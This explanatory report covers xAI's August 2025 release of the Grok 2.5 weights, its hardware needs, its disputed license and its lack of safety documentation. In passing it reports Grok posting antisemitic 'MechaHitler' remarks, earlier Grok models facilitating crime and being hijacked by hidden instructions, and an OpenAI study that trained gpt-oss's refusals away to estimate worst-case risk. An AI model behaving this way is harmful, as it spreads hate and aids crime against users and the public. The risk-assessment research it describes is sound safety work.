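# xAI's release of the Grok 2.5 weights in August 2025 and the dispute over its license

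## What did xAI release in August 2025?

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them, which many people know from X, the social network that Musk also owns. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported on the day. The business now trades as SpaceXSI. In August 2025 it was still a separate company under its old name.

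On Saturday, 23 August 2025, Musk announced on X that Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", was "now open source", and promised the same for Grok 3 in about six months. The files were on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face* (Çıtak, 2025) reproduced Musk's full post. Reuters's one-sentence report, *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (Dey, 2025), repeated his wording without comment.

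The release let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without its developer. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, whatever the license says and whether or not the developer also publishes code and data. Open source is a stricter term, which requires that the terms of release let anyone use, study, modify and share the work for any purpose. This definition comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and, since October 2024, a separate Open Source AI Definition. Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license that allows commercial use and sets no limits on purpose, qualifies as open source. xAI had used Apache 2.0 for its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded. For the new release,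 the company wrote its own license, which prohibits using the model to train other large AI models. Nobody disputes that the release had open weights, but Musk's description of it as "open source" is contested.

### Grok 2 or Grok 2.5?

Musk called the model Grok 2.5. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, described it as "Grok 2, a model trained and used at xAI in 2024", with no more specific version number or date.

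xAI had put at least two versions of Grok-2 into service that year. The company announced the first on 13 August 2024, together with a smaller sibling called Grok-2 mini, in xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024). In December 2024 xAI began to roll out "a new version of the Grok-2 model" to all users of X for free. It was three times faster, the company wrote, and better at accuracy, following instructions and handling several languages. Developers could rent it under the name grok-2-1212. Neither announcement contains the name Grok 2.5.

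Musk may have meant the December version. The phrase "our best model last year" fits it, since xAI had presented it as an improvement on the August one. But he was not consistent about the name. Earlier in August 2025, he had said that xAI would open-source Grok 2, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, and only the weights that followed fit that promise. The press and developers mostly treated the two names as one model. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model with its weights* used both names within three sentences, and *Grok 2*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of models, has "Grok 2 (aka Grok 2.5)".

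No source confirms which 2024 version the files contain. The December version seems more likely, but the only evidence for it is five words from Musk. The detailed benchmark scores that xAI published are for the August 2024 version, so they may not show how well the downloaded model performs.

### What the files contain

The download consists of 42 files totaling about 500 GB. It contains a post-trained model, which xAI first trained to predict text and then trained further to answer as a chatbot. xAI did not release the base model, the version from before the second stage, so researchers cannot compare the two to find out which behaviors came from each stage.

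xAI's instructions have three steps. The user downloads the files (and tries again if errors occur, which xAI warned might happen), starts a server with SGLang, a free program for running language models, and sends a test question asking the model its name. The answer should be Grok.

The released model works only with text, and users who examined the download found no support for images. At the 2024 launch, xAI had advertised Grok-2's ability to interpret images, citing scores of 69.0% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, and 93.6% on DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents. By December 2024, xAI was selling developers access to a separate image model, grok-2-vision-1212, so it most likely released only the text model.

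xAI did not describe the model's design or size on the download page. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* (2025) reported that the model had 268 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and a "mixture of experts" design with eight experts. Users then checked these details against the files.

Grok 2.5 is a mixture of experts, a design that saves computation. A language model passes each token, a word or piece of a word, through a stack of layers, and most of the parameters in each layer are in a component called the feed-forward block. A mixture of experts replaces that block with several, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can then store a great deal while using only some of its parameters for each token. Grok 2.5 has 64 such layers with eight experts in each, and the router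 picks two.

The fullest count of the model's parameters appeared in a Hugging Face discussion started by amgadhasan, *What do we know about the architecture so far?* The first answers were guesses. One user proposed about 260 billion parameters, with 30 billion in use at a time, and another concluded from the configuration file that the model was the same size as Grok-1, at 314 billion. A later reply calculated a total of 269,515,497,472 from the dimensions of every component. It listed 8.8 billion parameters for attention, the component that relates the tokens of a text to one another, but the dimensions give 9.7 billion. With that figure corrected and the small routers added, the parts add up exactly to the stated total.

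| Component | Parameters (billions) | In use for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, eight per layer | 206.2 | 51.5 |
| Shared feed-forward block | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Attention | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Token tables, routers and the rest | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Whole model (rounded) | 269.5 | 115 |

The press figure of 268 billion was thus slightly low. Sebastian Raschka (2025), who writes detailed comparisons of open-weight models, rounded the total to 270 billion and confirmed that the model has eight experts. He also pointed out the shared block in the table's second row, which processes every token regardless of which experts the router selects. This block is twice as wide as a single expert, so it does as much computation as the two selected experts combined.

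Raschka described Grok 2.5 as having an older design with a few large experts, whereas newer models tend to have many small ones. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Grok 2.5 is well under half that size but uses 115 billion, about three times as many. It therefore needs far more computation per token, and costs more to run, than you would expect from its total size.

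### Who could run it

Memory is the first obstacle, because a model runs at full speed only if all its weights fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) running it. The released files store each parameter in two bytes, so the reported 268 billion parameters take up 536 GB. The exact parameter count gives 539 GB, which matches Unsloth's figure. xAI's "approximately 500 GB" is consistent with both, since 539 billion bytes is about 502 of the slightly larger gigabytes that many computers use.

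xAI's launch command shrinks each parameter to one byte as the model loads. That halves the total to 268 GB, or 33.5 GB on each of eight GPUs. The number eight is not a suggestion: xAI had already cut the weights into eight slices, one for each processor. A GPU also needs room for the conversation it is working on, which explains why xAI asked for eight GPUs with more than 40 GB of memory each. At the original two bytes every GPU would have to hold 67 GB.

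Gaming hardware doesn't have enough memory. Eight cards with 24 GB each hold 192 GB in total, too little even for the one-byte version. A data-center server has enough, and Dell's catalog on Hugging Face lists one for xAI's *Grok 2*, the PowerEdge XE9680 with Nvidia H100 processors. Companies, well-equipped university groups and people willing to rent such a server by the hour could therefore run the model as xAI intended, but most individuals could not.

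Volunteers and small firms made it possible for somewhat more people to run the model. Unsloth shrank it to 118 GB, or about three and a half bits per parameter, using quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. According to Unsloth, this version runs at five or more tokens a second on a single Mac with 128 GB of memory, or on a PC with one 24 GB graphics card and 128 GB of ordinary memory. That is roughly reading speed, and good enough for one patient user. Unsloth promises "minimal accuracy loss", but gives no test scores comparing the compressed model with the original. Developers first had to write new code for llama.cpp, a free program for running models on personal computers, before the smaller version could work. Developers also added Grok-2 to vLLM, another widely used program for serving models.

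### What xAI did not publish

xAI released no training data, no training code and no technical paper. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026), an entry in a database at a Dutch university research center that grades how open AI models are, lists all three as missing, along with the base model and any account of the hardware that xAI trained on. The usual place for a summary of such things is the model card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its making, intended uses, test results and known risks. xAI's card has instructions for use and the name of the license, and nothing about safety.

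A user can therefore run, examine and retrain Grok 2.5, but cannot reproduce it or check what data xAI trained it on. Many open-weight releases have the same limit, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data and code for its OLMo models. Raschka recommends them as a blueprint for that reason, while conceding that they rarely top the rankings.

### A year-old model

When xAI introduced Grok-2 in August 2024, it was close to the best models available. xAI reported that it scored 56.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 53.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, it scored 76.1%, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o and 71.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An early version also ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on pairs of anonymous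 answers.

By August 2025, xAI had released two newer models, Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 in July. Other developers were also giving away newer models. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, on 5 August, 18 days before Musk's announcement. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* page lists the same date for an OpenAI open-weight model. Beebom judged that Grok 2.5 had never been very powerful, which is harsh given its 2024 scores, and named the Chinese models Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leading open models. Anyone who just wanted the best free model to build on had little reason to pick Grok 2.5.

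The release was appealing because outsiders seldom get to examine a model that a large American company has sold to the public, even a superseded one. Raschka called it "a rare look at a real production system", arguing that OpenAI had probably trained gpt-oss specially for the open-source community, whereas Grok 2.5 had been xAI's flagship. X's paying subscribers could use Grok-2 from August 2024, and all X users could from that December.

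Use of the weights since then has been modest. In September 2026 the repository page on Hugging Face showed 9,066 downloads over the previous month. That number doesn't measure how many people ran the model, because one user may download it several times and many who try will lack the hardware. The page's other counts are better evidence of serious work. After more than a year, it listed seven fine-tunes, which are versions someone has trained further for their own purpose, and ten quantized versions. No hosting company on the site offered to run Grok 2.5 for customers, although 92 users had asked for one, so most people without a server could not use it. By July 2026 Dell had marked the model as deprecated in its catalog and warned that it might be removed.

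## What does the license allow, and is the model open source?

Downloading the Grok 2.5 files counts as accepting xAI's terms. Under the license as revised on 4 November 2025 (xAI, 2025), the company gives users a worldwide right to use, copy, modify and share the model for free. xAI can revoke that right and did not list the grounds for doing so, so even a user who follows every rule could lose it.

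### Commercial use

Businesses may use Grok 2.5, but only if they and their affiliates follow xAI's acceptable use policy. Some press reports got this wrong. Beebom called the license "non-commercial", and All Things How, a website of technology guides, reported that it blocks commercial deployment. The Decoder correctly reported that companies may use the model within xAI's guidelines. The August 2025 version of the license already allowed commercial use, so a later change of terms does not explain these errors.

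Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make these policies binding by including them in terms of service or in a model's license. xAI's Grok 2 license permits commercial use only if the user follows the company's acceptable use policy, and a separate section requires every user, commercial or not, to comply with it.

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect in January 2025, was a short list under three headings: comply with the law, do not harm people or property, and respect guardrails and don't mislead. The license repeats all three. The current version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), took effect on 14 August 2026 and is much longer. It forbids using the service "or any Output" to develop machine learning models, products or services that compete with SpaceXSI, "whether directly or indirectly". The license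 links to the policy's web address without specifying a version, so a business that adopted Grok 2.5 in 2025 may now have to follow rules that did not exist then.

It is doubtful that the new rule applies to the downloaded weights. SpaceXSI wrote the policy for users of its "Service", meaning the hosted chatbot and related products, and "Output" is whatever that service returns. The same policy forbids copying, modifying and distributing the service, including its models. If those bans covered the weights, they would contradict the license, which allows all three. A company could reasonably argue that such rules apply only to the hosted product. But the license requires businesses to follow "all of the guardrails" in the policy, without specifying which apply to a model running on someone else's computer.

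### The training ban, the notice and the lawsuit clause

The license's training ban drew the most criticism. Users may not use the model, its derivatives or its outputs to "train, create, or improve" any foundational, large language or general-purpose AI model, except to modify or fine-tune xAI's own model. A law firm could fine-tune Grok 2.5 on its old contracts, but it could not use Grok's answers to fine-tune Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for the same job. It could probably still use those answers to train a small program that only sorts emails into urgent and routine, since that is neither a language model nor general-purpose.

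Anyone who shares the model, or a product that incorporates it, must include the license and a copyright notice and prominently display "Powered by xAI".

The license ends at once if the user breaches it. It also ends if the user sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent, copyright or other intellectual property, unless the user is responding to a similar lawsuit. The user must then delete every copy and derivative. For example, a newspaper that ran Grok 2.5 would lose the right to use it if the newspaper sued xAI claiming that the model infringed the copyright in its articles.

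### What changed in November 2025

ZDNET's *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell*, which Hi-Network reposted on 26 August 2025, gives the fullest contemporary account of the August license. It describes the same condition on commercial use and the same kind of lawsuit clause as the November version. The training ban differs only in its exception, which covered fine-tuning "of Grok 2" in August and "of xAI Materials" in November. The November version also changed the license's name from the Grok 2 Community License Agreement to the xAI Community License Agreement. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* confirms that the August license was also revocable and already required the "Powered by xAI" notice.

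xAI kept the main terms but extended the license from one model to anything it chose to put under it. The likely reason is Grokipedia, its online encyclopedia. On 5 November, one day after the date on the revised license, a service that tracks changes to web pages detected new xAI terms that added Grokipedia, as Zhu (2025) reported in *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*. By April 2026, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) placed Grokipedia's content under the license published with the Grok 2.5 weights. The training ban therefore extends to Grokipedia's articles, although some may also carry a Creative Commons license that permits reuse.

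Someone who downloaded the weights in August accepted the August terms and can argue that those terms still apply, but this gives them little protection because xAI can revoke the license.

The licensor's name has changed too. The license names X.AI LLC, which was still the contracting party in xAI's consumer terms of April 2026 and its *Terms of Service* for businesses that May, after SpaceX had bought the company. By 27 October, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) instead named SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and called the license the "SpaceXSI Community License Agreement", linking to the same file. The terms do not explain whether this is the old company renamed or a different one. The change should matter little to users, because the license lets xAI transfer the agreement to another company, including in a merger.

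### Two clauses that conflict

The revised license contradicts itself about training on Grok's answers. The training ban in section 2(b) covers "outputs (including generated data)", but under section 4 the agreement "does not impose any restrictions or obligations with respect to any use" of the model's outputs. A developer who trains a new language model on Grok's answers therefore breaks section 2(b), even though section 4 leaves that use unrestricted.

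xAI would argue that a specific rule overrides a general one, which is how courts often resolve such conflicts. Section 4 would still do some work: users could publish, edit or sell Grok's answers, and only training would be off limits. Another way to reconcile the clauses is to separate the user from everyone else. The person who accepted the license could not train on the answers, but a stranger who found them online could.

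The developer would read section 4 literally. The ban would then still stop anyone from building a rival model out of the weights themselves, but the word "outputs" in section 2(b) would have no effect, a result courts tend to avoid. Courts may read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, here xAI, but usually as a last resort. xAI's reading is probably stronger because section 2(b) explicitly mentions training and generated data, and a developer would be rash to rely on section 4 without asking xAI first.

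The passage ZDNET quoted shows that the August text already banned training on outputs. It is less certain that the text contained the sentence in section 4, which ZDNET did not discuss. The revised version of that sentence refers awkwardly to outputs from "applicable model related Materials", which looks like older wording that xAI adapted when the license also had to cover an encyclopedia. If so, the conflict dates from the original release.

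### Three users

A university lab that wants to study the model's internals can do most of what it needs to under the license. It may inspect and alter the weights and publish the results, including the altered model if the license and notices go with it. Safety testing is more difficult because both versions of the acceptable use policy forbid getting around safeguards without xAI's approval, which researchers do when they try to get a model to give harmful answers. The training ban might also apply to a lab that used what it learned from Grok 2.5 to improve another language model, if a court read "improve" broadly. Apache 2.0 would remove both problems, and its copyright grant is irrevocable.

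A company could fine-tune Grok 2.5 on its own records and sell it as a customer-support chatbot. It would have to display the "Powered by xAI" notice and, under the 2026 policy, be open about its use of AI and keep the chatbot from making high-stakes decisions, such as those about insurance. If it also sold the chatbot to other firms, SpaceXSI might call it a competitor. The company would be responsible for safety measures and any third-party copyright claims, while the license caps xAI's liability at $100. Under Apache 2.0, the company would not have to display the notice or follow the conduct policy, but it would still bear the legal risk, since that license also disclaims warranties and most liability.

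The Grok 2.5 license does not let developers train a new language model on Grok's answers. Apache 2.0 would let them do so and sell the result without paying xAI.

### Is it open source?

The day after the announcement, Ha (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5* that the AI engineer Tim Kellogg had called the license "custom with some anti-competitive terms". ZDNET accused Musk of "open-washing", or claiming the credit for open source without meeting its terms. It said the license fails to meet them because of the training ban, the condition on commercial use and the lawsuit clause.

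The training ban alone keeps the license from being open source. The Open Source Definition prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavor, and building general-purpose AI is a field of endeavor. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director at the time, told ZDNET that no license with "limitations on the field of use" complies with the definition. The condition on commercial use violates the definition for the same reason. Many of the forbidden uses are plainly harmful, but an open-source license must leave prohibiting them to the law.

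The lawsuit clause is weaker evidence that the license isn't open source, because Apache 2.0 has one too. Under Apache, a user who sues anyone claiming that the software infringes a patent loses the patent rights that came with it but keeps the right to copy and modify it. xAI's clause also covers suits over copyright and other intellectual property, and it ends the whole license, so ZDNET was right to call it more restrictive. But the Mozilla Public License, which the OSI approves, can also end all of a user's rights after a patent suit. And xAI's clause is milder than Apache's in one way, because it exempts users who are only countersuing.

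Even with a less restrictive license, Grok 2.5 would not meet the OSI's newer Open Source AI Definition, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. xAI published neither. OpenAI's gpt-oss also falls short of the definition, despite its Apache license. Maffulli cited OLMo 2 and Molmo, both from the Allen Institute for AI, as models that meet it. A user in the Tildes discussion *xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5* thought it disingenuous to call a model open source when nobody can reproduce it, but doubted that any developer could publish its training data without getting sued.

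Independent catalogs support the critics' view. The European Open Source AI Index describes the license as "not an OSI recognised open license", and ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licenses, lists it under "Proprietary Free". Whether a model counts as open source can have legal consequences, since the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties.

Some critics think even "open weights" is too generous a term. ZDNET endorsed a commenter who preferred "weights-available", arguing that weights with restrictions on use are not open. This dispute is about terminology. Grok 2.5 has open weights in the usual sense, and the narrower definition would also exclude Llama.

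### The case for xAI's terms

xAI had no obligation to release anything, and most of what people want to do with a model is possible under its license. The blog Alpha Insights' *Thoughts on Grok 2.5* praised the terms as a middle ground that lets companies build products but not "bootstrap a competitor". The worry behind this is real. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, so a rival could benefit from xAI's spending at little cost.

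The license's ban on distilling Grok 2.5 protected very little, because the model was a year old and better ones were available on freer terms. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025 under the permissive MIT license and invited developers to distill it.

Llama is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Meta's Llama 3 license, from April 2024, had nearly the same training ban, but Meta dropped it three months later for Llama 3.1, a year before xAI adopted its own. Developers may now train other models on Llama's outputs if the names of the models they release begin with "Llama".

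| Model | License | Commercial use | Training other models on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2.5 | xAI's own | Yes, within the acceptable use policy | No, though section 4 conflicts |
| Llama 3 | Meta's own | Yes, but the largest companies need Meta's permission | No |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own | Same as Llama 3 | Yes, with "Llama" in the new model's name |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
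| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | Yes | Yes |

*7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026) collects several licenses that other developers wrote themselves. The French company Mistral withholds its Devstral 2 model from companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, and the Chinese company Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before they use Kimi K3. Those limits depend on the size of the business, while xAI's depends on what the user wants to build. Moonshot also calls K3 "open weight" instead of "open source", as Musk could have done with Grok 2.5, and Willison counted that in Moonshot's favor.

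### Could xAI enforce the training ban?

xAI would probably find the license's restrictions hard to enforce. Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that terms like these are much weaker than they look, and that bans on competition are weaker still than bans on harmful use. They reasoned that copyright protects the work of human authors, while an automated calculation produces a model's weights and the model produces its answers. If xAI owns no copyright in either, it has little to license. A federal appeals court later strengthened the point about answers in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), confirming that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

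xAI could still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who had agreed to the terms. Its instructions have users run a download command, with no step at which they click to accept, so a defendant might deny having agreed to anything. A developer who collected Grok's answers from other people's websites would have a better defense still.

Federal copyright law may also override the contract. Courts sometimes reject contract claims that would give a company a private version of copyright. On this ground, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit in May 2024 by Musk's X Corp. against Bright Data, which copied and sold public posts from X against the site's terms. xAI might do better in Texas, where its license requires all disputes to be heard. The federal appeals court for that region held in *Taquino v. Teledyne Monarch Rubber* (1990) that copyright law did not override a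 contract claim, because the claim required a broken promise as well as copying.

xAI would first have to find out about the breach. Henderson and Lemley observed that developers had enforced such terms only by suspending accounts. xAI can do this with the hosted Grok, where it can notice a customer who requests millions of answers. Someone who runs Grok 2.5 on their own server has no account to suspend, and xAI's best clue might be a new model whose output says it is Grok.

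## What safety information came with the weights?

No safety information came with the weights. The Grok 2.5 card on Hugging Face only names the license and explains how to run the model. xAI included no safety evaluations and no description of known risks or intended uses, and the page still had none of these in September 2026.

The only safety advice is in the license. In the November 2025 version, xAI makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". That is fair to ask of a company building a product, but to choose a filter, the company needs to know what the model does without one, and xAI didn't provide that information.

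xAI does not appear to have published safety tests of the model earlier. The scores from the model's August 2024 launch measure ability in subjects such as math and science. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, described the August 2025 card for Grok 4, released a year after Grok-2, as the company's first model card.

One passage in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated three days before Musk announced the weights, probably applies to Grok 2.5. xAI wrote that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". They were also prone to hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a text take control of the model. xAI did not specify which generations it meant, but there had been only three. The company did not repeat the warning when it released the Grok 2.5 weights.

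### Why this matters more for weights

A company that hosts a model can correct it after release. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix it. According to Willison, xAI's later postmortem attributed the remarks to lines in the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before each conversation. xAI could rewrite those lines for every user at once.

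xAI doesn't control downloaded copies of Grok 2.5. Whoever runs a copy writes its system prompt, and xAI can't see the conversations or take the files back. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) treats open models as a separate kind of risk because OpenAI can't add protections or revoke access after release.

The July posts almost certainly came from a newer model, so they are weak evidence of how Grok 2.5 behaves. They show how much a system prompt can change a Grok model's behavior.

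### xAI's own safety documents

xAI (2025) issued its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, the date on the Grok 4 model card. The framework is xAI's policy for preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control of its models. It covers the "development, deployment, and release of AI models such as Grok", which could include Grok 2.5, but it does not mention open weights or older models.

Most of the safeguards in the framework depend on xAI running the model. Filters screen conversations for requests about biological and chemical weapons. xAI accepts a model for deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on those subjects. In an emergency, the company may revoke accounts or shut the system down. It may also reserve a model's full functionality for trusted parties, but everyone who downloads the weights gets the same access.

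The framework stems from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which xAI and 15 other companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) appeared that month with its thresholds still marked "X%". It applied only to future models "not currently in development", which excluded Grok-2. xAI promised an update within three months and missed that deadline too (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*). The August version has actual thresholds and no longer excludes existing models, but it doesn't mention the Seoul commitments.

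xAI could argue that neither the commitments nor the framework required a report on Grok 2.5. The Seoul text concerns models that match the most advanced ones, and by August 2025 this one didn't. The framework focuses on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which may be beyond what a 2024 model could help with. Even so, xAI could have explained that reasoning in a paragraph on the model's page.

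xAI also had safety tests ready. For the Grok 4 model card, it removed the model's safeguards and measured its knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, mostly with public benchmarks. Grok 4 scored at least 60% on a test of practical virology, while human experts scored 22.1%. With safeguards on, the model answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests. xAI credited much of that result to the system prompt, and it also used input filters. The Grok 2.5 card includes no recommended system prompt or filter.

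Three days after Musk's announcement, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for another new model. It has kept publishing model cards since, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a changelog of corrected results. So xAI knew how to document a model in August 2025, but it did so only for the models it was selling.

### What OpenAI did for gpt-oss

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with a full model card and a study of the worst harm someone could do with the larger one, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI. They reasoned that testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is not enough, because an attacker can train the refusals away.

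They therefore took the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. Then they trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version retrained on biology beat the estimated score of human experts. On the other biology tests, much of the improvement came from browsing. The version retrained for hacking barely improved on the released model, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

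The researchers compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and about as well on biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. It was only slightly ahead of the best open models from other developers. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk and went ahead.

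The company was judging its own product. It also didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The study still gives outsiders a method and results to dispute, which xAI's release does not.

### Who objected?

Most critics of the Grok 2.5 release focused on its license. The Indian magazine Outlook Business did raise safety in its report, but its concern was the hateful and conspiratorial answers that earlier versions of Grok had produced, not a lack of documentation with the download.

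The sharper safety criticism that summer concerned xAI in general. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the missing report with Musk's own warnings about AI. Willison also complained that Grok 4 had no model card, and quoted the programmer Ian Bicking's argument that if a small change to a prompt could produce the July posts, xAI must have been laxer about safety than other developers. xAI published a Grok 4 model card a month later, which answered the complaint about missing documentation. The LessWrong post then argued that the new framework would reduce risk very little.

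*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual Stanford report, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items about what they disclose. xAI got 14 points, tied for last with the image company Midjourney, while the average was about 41. The index assessed Grok 3, though, so the score does not apply to the Grok 2.5 release.

Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI credit for publishing ability tests and terms of use, among other things, but none for listing the risks it had considered, reporting risk tests or describing its safeguards. For all three, the assessors looked at the February draft and not the August framework. xAI also got zero for open weights, a point that Grok 2.5 would have earned. The researchers had to collect xAI's information themselves, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so some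 of the gap reflects xAI's lack of participation.

### How much risk did the release add?

The best defense of xAI is that Grok 2.5 gave bad actors nothing they didn't already have. On a version of the science test GPQA, the larger gpt-oss model scored 80.1% and the smaller one 71.5%, compared with 56.0% for Grok-2. The smaller gpt-oss model also needs only 16 GB of memory, far less than Grok 2.5. Someone looking for help with a weapon would have had little reason to choose Grok 2.5, which is weaker and harder to run.

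OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests and filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, while nobody outside xAI knows whether xAI did the same for Grok 2.5. This difference may be small against a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues easily removed gpt-oss's refusals, and they found no clear sign that reducing the amount of biology data had lowered its scores.

Safety training matters more for ordinary use. A business that puts Grok 2.5 in a customer chatbot will probably not retrain it to be harmful, but it may not notice that the model will help with fraud or repeat slurs if a customer tries to make it do so. Better open models don't reduce that risk for a business that has already chosen Grok 2.5.

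The defense is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving Grok 2.5 and the best open models of August 2025 the same harmful fine-tuning, then comparing them on biology and hacking tests. If Grok 2.5 scored lower on every test, its release would have added little to what attackers could do. For ordinary use, researchers could measure how often the unmodified model complies with harmful requests, with and without a system prompt. The main obstacles are the hardware required and xAI's ban on getting around safeguards without its approval.

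Wallace and colleagues also warned against considering only the risk a release adds. If every developer compares its model with the last open release, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous release. This concern applies less to Grok 2.5, which was behind the leading open models, than to a model that surpasses them.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act may eventually force xAI to disclose more. It requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models under a free and open-source license can be exempt from these duties. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

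The Grok 2.5 license would almost certainly not qualify as open source under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines allow an open-source license to require attribution and sharing on similar terms, and to include proportionate restrictions for safety. Its ban on training other general-purpose models protects xAI's business, so it doesn't fit any of these exceptions. The Commission also expects the developer to publish the model's capabilities and limitations, and the card has neither. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

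Even a better license might not have exempted xAI, because the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The dataset *Compute-intensive models* puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and cites a statement by xAI that Grok 2 used more. If the presumption applied, xAI would also have to test the model for systemic risks and reduce them. It could contest the label by showing that Grok 2.5 doesn't match the most advanced models, which should not be difficult now.

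The deadline depends on when xAI first offered the model in the EU. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the EU market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later versions from the same original training run as one model. If Europeans could use Grok-2 in 2024, xAI therefore has until August 2027, even though it uploaded the weights on 23 August 2025. If they couldn't, the duties applied from the day of the upload, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

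To comply, xAI would have to publish only one of these documents, the training-data summary. It would have to give the technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies building on the model, so safety tests might not appear on the model's page.

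## How does the release compare with Grok-1 and with Musk's promises?

xAI had opened a model once before. On 11 March 2024, less than two weeks after suing OpenAI, Musk said that xAI would open-source Grok that week. He gave no other details, as Engadget's *Elon Musk says xAI will open source its Grok chatbot this week* noted. The weights of Grok-1 appeared on Sunday, 17 March.

Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters and used about a quarter of them for each token, according to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024). It was a base model that xAI had finished pre-training in October 2023 and had not fine-tuned for dialogue or any other purpose. xAI released the weights and the code for running them under Apache 2.0. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that xAI said very little about the training data, which the announcement described only as "a large amount of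 text data".

| | Grok-1 | Grok 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| License | Apache 2.0 | xAI's own, with a training ban |
| Type of model | Raw base model | Finished chat model |
| Code | Code for running the model | None, but works with SGLang |
| Training data | Not released | Not released |
| Documentation | Short post giving size and design | Instructions for use only |
| Time from first public use to release | Four and a half months | Just over a year |

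The delays in the table are based on the chronology of models in *Grok (xAI)*, a reference page on systems-analysis.ru. If the Grok 2.5 files contain the December 2024 version, xAI waited about eight months to release them, which is still longer than it waited with Grok-1.

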